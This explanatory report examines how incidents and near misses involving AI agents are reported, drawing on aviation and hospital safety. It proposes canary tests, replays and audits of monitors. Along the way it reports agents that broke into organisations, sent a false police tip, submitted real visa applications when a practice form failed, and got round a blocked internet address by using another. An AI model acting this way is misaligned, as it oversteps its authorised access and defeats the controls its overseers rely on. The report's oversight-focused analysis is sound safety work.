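| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
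| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | October |

In each case, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the event. Anthropic took up to about three months to find its break-ins and then six days to publish them. Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report the false tip, and nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed it.

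The visa applications also took months to become public. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Hoefer writes that none were processed and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Anthropic told the public in October.

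The fixed legal deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer can meet them all even if it takes three months to notice that its agent broke into a company. Developers may also have a reason to search less, because each discovery creates a duty to report. One remedy would be to require developers to search their old logs whenever another company discloses a relevant event. Anthropic did such a search voluntarily in July.

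Published accounts also leave out facts that other operators need. Most accounts in the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues do not establish what the safeguard did. AISI and Anthropic each published the total number of runs and the number in which agents had gone out of bounds, but OpenAI has not published equivalent figures for alerts in its hacking tests, so outsiders can't judge how unusual the June alert was.

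### GovAI's proposals

GovAI observes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. Several places already required some reporting, so it concludes that the rules have important gaps. Its brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations:

1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover events during training, testing and internal use.
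3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons.

The fourth matters most to outsiders. Cable and colleagues could link only some of the suspicious scans on urlquery.net to OpenAI's agents, and the site's owners can't warn an operator if they don't know who it is.

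The Hugging Face breach supports the third recommendation, because the voluntary investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how staff handled the earlier warnings. An investigator with legal powers could have asked who saw the message board in May and whom they told. According to GovAI, the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

Independent investigations are expensive, judging by the cost of the model access that Wijk and colleagues needed, and few people have the skills to do them. A government would have to reserve them for the most serious events. It would also have to choose the cases itself, since a company that picks its own investigator can also limit what the investigator asks.

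### Reporting beyond frontier developers

Many of the organisations whose agents caused trouble in 2026, including PocketOS, Trajectory Labs and AISI, did not develop the models their agents used. The duties in the table above fall on developers, who may never hear of an event in a customer's systems.

Operators also know things that the developer doesn't, such as which permissions the agent had and whether a backup worked. The SAFE draft therefore invites organisations that deploy agents, cloud and tool providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

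The argument against legally requiring every operator to report near misses is that there would be too many reports. About one in ten Claude Code sessions at Gusto included a refused action, and a small company has no safety department to sort through them. A more practical rule would require small operators to report only serious harm or a breach of someone else's system, and let them report near misses voluntarily through the model's developer. The developer would then see when the same failure occurred at many customers, but it would have a commercial reason not to disclose it. Sending a copy of each report to an independent body would reduce that problem.

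### Keeping learning apart from enforcement

GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The argument against this is that people are less candid with an authority that can punish them, which is why the FAA asked NASA to collect pilots' reports. A company facing a fine might have lawyers draft each report to describe the event as narrowly as the law allows, and it might discourage staff from looking for more.

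The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates voluntary information sharing, which can be informal and continuous, from formal incident reporting. The distinction is sensible, though the Forum's members have an interest in keeping legal duties few. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, likewise treat mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as different parts of a reporting system's design. They also distinguish systems run by regulators from those run by other agencies.

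If sharing is purely voluntary, a company can report its harmless events and leave out the embarrassing ones. A combined system adapted from aviation's arrangements could work as follows, although nobody has tried it with agents.

1. The operator tells affected people and organisations at once, whatever else it keeps confidential.
2. It must report serious harm, and any breach of someone else's system, to an authority that can investigate and impose penalties.
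3. It sends other near misses to a separate body that has no power to punish. That body removes names and publishes the lessons.
4. The law stops regulators and plaintiffs from using a near-miss report as evidence, but they can still demand the original logs.

Under the fourth rule, as under the FAA's rule for pilots, a company could not escape responsibility by reporting first, because the facts would still be available from other sources. A legislature would have to create this protection, because an industry group such as SAFE cannot limit what a court may demand.

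## Checking that reports lead to changes

Organisations can collect and share reports for years without removing the hazard the reports describe. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Several organisations already held evidence of close calls there. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes what they did with that evidence.

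### The close calls near Reagan National Airport

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to runway 33, where the airliner was about to land. Helicopters there were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. At that height over the river's eastern bank, a helicopter had about 75 feet of vertical clearance from an airliner on the normal approach path, and less if it flew farther from the bank. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew would have believed they were within the limit.

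Controllers usually relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot said twice that he had the airliner in sight. The NTSB concluded that he had probably identified the wrong aircraft.

After the crash, analysts searched the records from October 2021 to December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions when a commercial aircraft and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Separately, pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters between February 2020 and October 2024.

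No organisation put this evidence together before the crash.

| Organisation | What it had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control | Radar tracks, automatic risk reports and controllers' reports | Routine use of the radar data to measure how close helicopters came to airliners |
| ASIAS, an FAA programme that pools airlines' safety data | Pilots' reports, flight data and access to some of the FAA's proximity data | Active monitoring of the proximity data |
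| PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner | Its own pilots' reports and collision warnings | Access to the FAA's proximity data |
| US Army | A near-miss reporting tool that contained no events near the airport | Flight data monitoring, and any part in ASIAS |

WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that "the data was there" but nobody had analysed it effectively.

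Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. It gives no such instructions below 900 feet during a descent, and the collision took place well below that height. The rate near the airport looked reassuring, at 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally, but it did not cover descents below 900 feet. An operator could similarly mistake an agent for safe because it triggers few alerts, when the monitor does not cover the agent's most dangerous actions.

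### What controllers had proposed

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport then formed a working group and proposed moving that stretch of Route 4 east, over a motorway. Members of the group recalled no formal response, though one remembered being told that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB could not obtain any record of the requests or replies.

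In 2022 the group suggested several changes to the helicopter chart. The FAA adopted the ones that moved helicopter zone boundaries to address noise complaints. The group also wanted to mark three "hotspots" with a higher risk of collision, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its charts used "hotspot" for places on the ground.

The FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the crash and about twelve years after controllers first asked. It has since said the closure is permanent.

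### Why the evidence changed nothing

FAA software scanned radar data and sent the riskiest encounters to a review team. The software produced 874 reports for the area around Reagan National Airport (DCA) between June 2022 and May 2025, according to the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls during the same period. The reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. The rules for keeping aircraft apart by sight, known as visual separation, set no minimum distance, so two aircraft could pass very close without breaking one.

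FAA rules also required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce documents showing that anyone had done one. Helicopter operators rarely learned that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

Working practices had also drifted from the formal rules. An army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had found it. Homendy calls this gap between habit and rules normalization of deviance, Vaughan's term. Controllers approved visual separation on the assumption that pilots could see the other aircraft, and this practice had almost always worked.

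The numbers are easier to interpret after the crash. The 15,214 encounters were 1.6% of commercial flights at the airport, and the radar data did not show whether the pilots had each other in sight. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", which made airports hard to compare. But the controllers based their 2013 proposal on a near collision and a map, and someone could have answered it without these statistics. The NTSB listed the failure to act on such recommendations as part of the probable cause, along with the failure to review the routes and the available data.

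An operator of agents can at least assign each proposal to a named person who must accept or refuse it in writing by a set date. If that person refuses because of a definition, as with the hotspots, they should also have to say what will happen to the hazard.

### Weak fixes in hospitals

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who studies safety in health care and aviation, argues that hospitals copied aviation's reporting systems but came to value the quantity of reports over investigating them. Hospitals collect far more reports than anyone can examine properly, and the totals are used to judge how safe a hospital is, even though voluntary reports cannot show this.

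Even a full investigation may lead to little change. After a serious event, hospital staff often do a root cause analysis to find the underlying causes and recommend actions. Safety specialists rank these actions higher the less they depend on people's memory and attention. The agent examples below are based on an adapted version of that ranking.

| Strength | In a hospital | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
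| Strong | A connector that does not fit the wrong tube | A token that cannot delete live data |
| Medium | A checklist, or more staff on a shift | A second monitor, or a confirmation step |
| Weak | Training, a warning or a new policy | A new line in the agent's instructions |

In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (2018), Peter Hibbert and colleagues assessed 1,137 recommendations from 227 root cause analyses in Victoria, Australia, and rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues found much the same pattern at an American academic medical institution. Training was the most common type among the 499 solutions staff proposed, and some kinds of event recurred even after repeated analyses.

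A strong action may be the wrong choice if it costs too much or creates a new hazard, and the ranking is based on judgement about how actions work rather than measurements of their effects. The difference between weak and strong actions still matters. Near Washington, for example, marking hotspots on a chart would have been a weak action and moving the route a strong one. The ranking is also consistent with what has happened with agents, since neither SaaStr's code freeze nor OpenAI's change to its standing instructions fully stopped the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

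An operator can therefore label each completed fix as strong, medium or weak and track the proportions. If nine out of ten are new instructions to the agent, the reports are probably changing very little.

### Whether reporting reduces harm

Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of hospital reporting in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015). They found some evidence that reports had led hospitals to change how they worked, but little evidence that patients' outcomes improved, so it remains uncertain whether such changes reduce harm.

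Results from other industries are sometimes more encouraging. Joyce Ranney and Thomas Raslear reported in *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012) that derailments fell at one American railway site during a trial of confidential close-call reporting. Derailments are closer to the outcome that matters, but the result comes from a single site. A railway that agrees to such a trial may also be improving in other ways, and a site that starts after a bad year is likely to have a better one next even if the trial has no effect.

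Serious harm is also too rare for most organisations to measure whether reporting reduces it. Suppose an operator has four serious incidents a year, and a new reporting system cuts the true rate to two. If incidents are independent, the operator would have about a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer in a year even if the system had no effect. It would need around five years of data to make luck an unlikely explanation. Over that time it would see about ten incidents instead of the expected 20, and the chance of seeing ten or fewer if the system had no effect would be about 1%. By then the models, tools and tasks would all have changed, which could also explain the drop.

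An operator can't wait that long, so it has to test the steps between a report and a safer system. These tests provide weaker evidence than a fall in harm would, but their results are available within weeks.

### What a rising count means

The number of near misses on record depends on how many occur and on how many of those the operator finds. Suppose the monitor and staff together find 120 near misses in one quarter and 180 in the next. Safety appears to have become 50% worse. But if tests with known events show that the operator found 60% of them in the first quarter and 90% in the second, the estimated true number is 200 in both:

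120 ÷ 0.6 = 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200

If the share had stayed at 60%, the estimate for the second quarter would be 300, and the agent or its work would have become more dangerous. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the count alone. Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues, in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), found no significant relationship between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates.

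Test events may be easier to find than real ones, so the correction works best for comparing quarters that used the same kinds of test.

Counts become much less informative once people's pay or reputation depends on them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) describes an example from the English health service, which wanted ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Some ambulance services "corrected" their recorded times to bring them under the limit.

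For agents, a target of fewer near misses would give staff a reason to leave them out or label them as ordinary errors. A target of more reports would fill the database with trivial ones. If managers reward teams for closing records quickly, teams will mark more of them "explained" on thin evidence. It is safer to use the near-miss count to decide what to investigate and keep it out of bonuses and performance reviews. For the same reason, someone outside the team should run the checks below.

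### Planting test events

Airport security offers a precedent for testing a system with planted events. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. Counting the weapons that screeners found could not have revealed this failure rate, because the count leaves out the weapons they missed.

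An operator could place a decoy token, which grants no access, somewhere an agent should not look, and then have a scripted agent use it. One person outside the on-call team would know about the test and be ready to end it. The operator would record when the agent used the token, when the monitor flagged it, when a person opened the alert and when someone stopped the agent. National Law Review reports that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and attacks on the monitors themselves, as well as "canaries", decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary.

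Testing the whole chain is important. The following hypothetical results come from 40 planted events that each call for a halt within 15 minutes.

| Stage | Events that reached it in time |
|---|---|
| The monitor raised an alert | 36 |
| A person opened the alert | 32 |
| Someone with authority to stop the agent received it | 14 |

The monitor caught 90%, but only 35% reached anyone who could act. Better detection would barely help this operator, which should find out why people who opened the alert did not pass it on. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review can exist in name while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it, and this test can reveal when that happens.

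The operator should run tests at night, at weekends and during busy periods. Homendy said investigators could hear the collision alarm in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions from the half hour before the Washington collision. A test in a quiet tower would therefore have shown little about how controllers respond to the alarm.

A test fails if a severe event doesn't reach anyone with the power to stop it, or if the detection rate falls after an update. A pass applies only to the kinds of event the testers thought of. Staff may also recognise a test, or mistake a real alert for one. They should treat every alert as real until the person running the test confirms otherwise, and tests should be rare enough that this remains the sensible assumption.

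### Replaying the original event

After a fix, staff can replay the original incident to verify that the stronger controls would have caught it. The US agencies' practices include this step before a restart, according to National Law Review. The agencies also tell operators to check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and the shutdown mechanism work, and to record the remaining risk that someone has accepted.

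Staff can test a fix by replaying the recorded tool calls against the new controls in a sandbox. This is quick and gives a clear answer. If the new permission check lets the original deletion through, the fix has failed. But a replay only repeats the recorded calls, whereas a live agent blocked by the check might try another command.

The other way is to restore the sandbox to its state just before the mistake, give the agent the same history and let it continue many times. This shows whether a live agent finds a way around the control, and it needs fewer runs than starting the task again. Suppose the agent makes the mistake in one in 1,000 complete runs, but in one in ten runs restarted from the restored state. If the fix had no effect, all of 30 restarted runs would avoid the mistake only about 4% of the time. Similar evidence from complete runs would require about 3,000 in a row without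 the mistake.

Staff should judge the replay by whether the agent reached the harmful outcome by any means, not only by whether it repeated the original command. In the Trajectory Labs tests, blocking one internet address worked as intended, but an agent then used another.

Even a perfect replay covers only one event under one set of conditions. Like OpenAI's replay of its agents' July activity, it provides little evidence about unfamiliar cases. Staff can vary the test by changing file names, moving the token or rewording the request. They should also run a few ordinary tasks, because a control that blocks everything would pass every replay.

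### Reopening closed records

The operator can draw a random sample of closed anomalies each quarter and ask someone who did not work on them to decide each one again. The reviewer should see the evidence before the original disposition. They check whether the evidence supports closing each record, whether the fix is still in place and whether the event has recurred.

Suppose an operator has 1,200 closed records, and the reviewer samples 60 and would reopen 6. The best estimate is that staff closed 10% of all the records wrongly, or about 120, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The operator should then look for what the six have in common, such as one team or one vague definition, and review all the records that share it.

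The sample should include proposals that managers refused. For example, reopening the hotspot proposal a year later would have shown that the risk of collision remained because of the refusal.

The reviewer also needs to ask a different question than the first team did. If reviewers had misjudged 5% of the FAA's 874 automatic reports, a random sample of 60 would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one of the errors. But a second reviewer who also checked mainly for broken rules would probably have missed the error. One who asked how far apart the aircraft were, and what had kept them from colliding, would have been more likely to catch it.

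This check cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. A reviewer who depends on the first team's manager may also be reluctant to disagree. Homendy reports that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and that one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final. A reviewer from another department or from outside the company has less reason to fear retaliation.

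### Counting expired acceptances

Software can list the acceptances that have passed their expiry date and check whether the agent still has the access they allowed. Even one overdue acceptance with live access means that the automatic withdrawal has failed. The length of the delay also matters, because three acceptances that are a day late may reflect a holiday, while one that is 70 days late means that nobody is checking the list.

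An operator can keep this count at zero by renewing every acceptance, so it should also count renewals that cite no new evidence. If managers renewed 25 of 30 acceptances with the same text as before, the dates are having little effect. Reading a few renewals will show whether anyone repeated the tests behind them.

The count also leaves out hazards that nobody formally accepted, since they have no expiry date. Staff can find some of these by comparing the list with the permissions that agents hold and asking who approved each dangerous one. A permission with no recorded approval needs a decision, even if the agent has never misused it.
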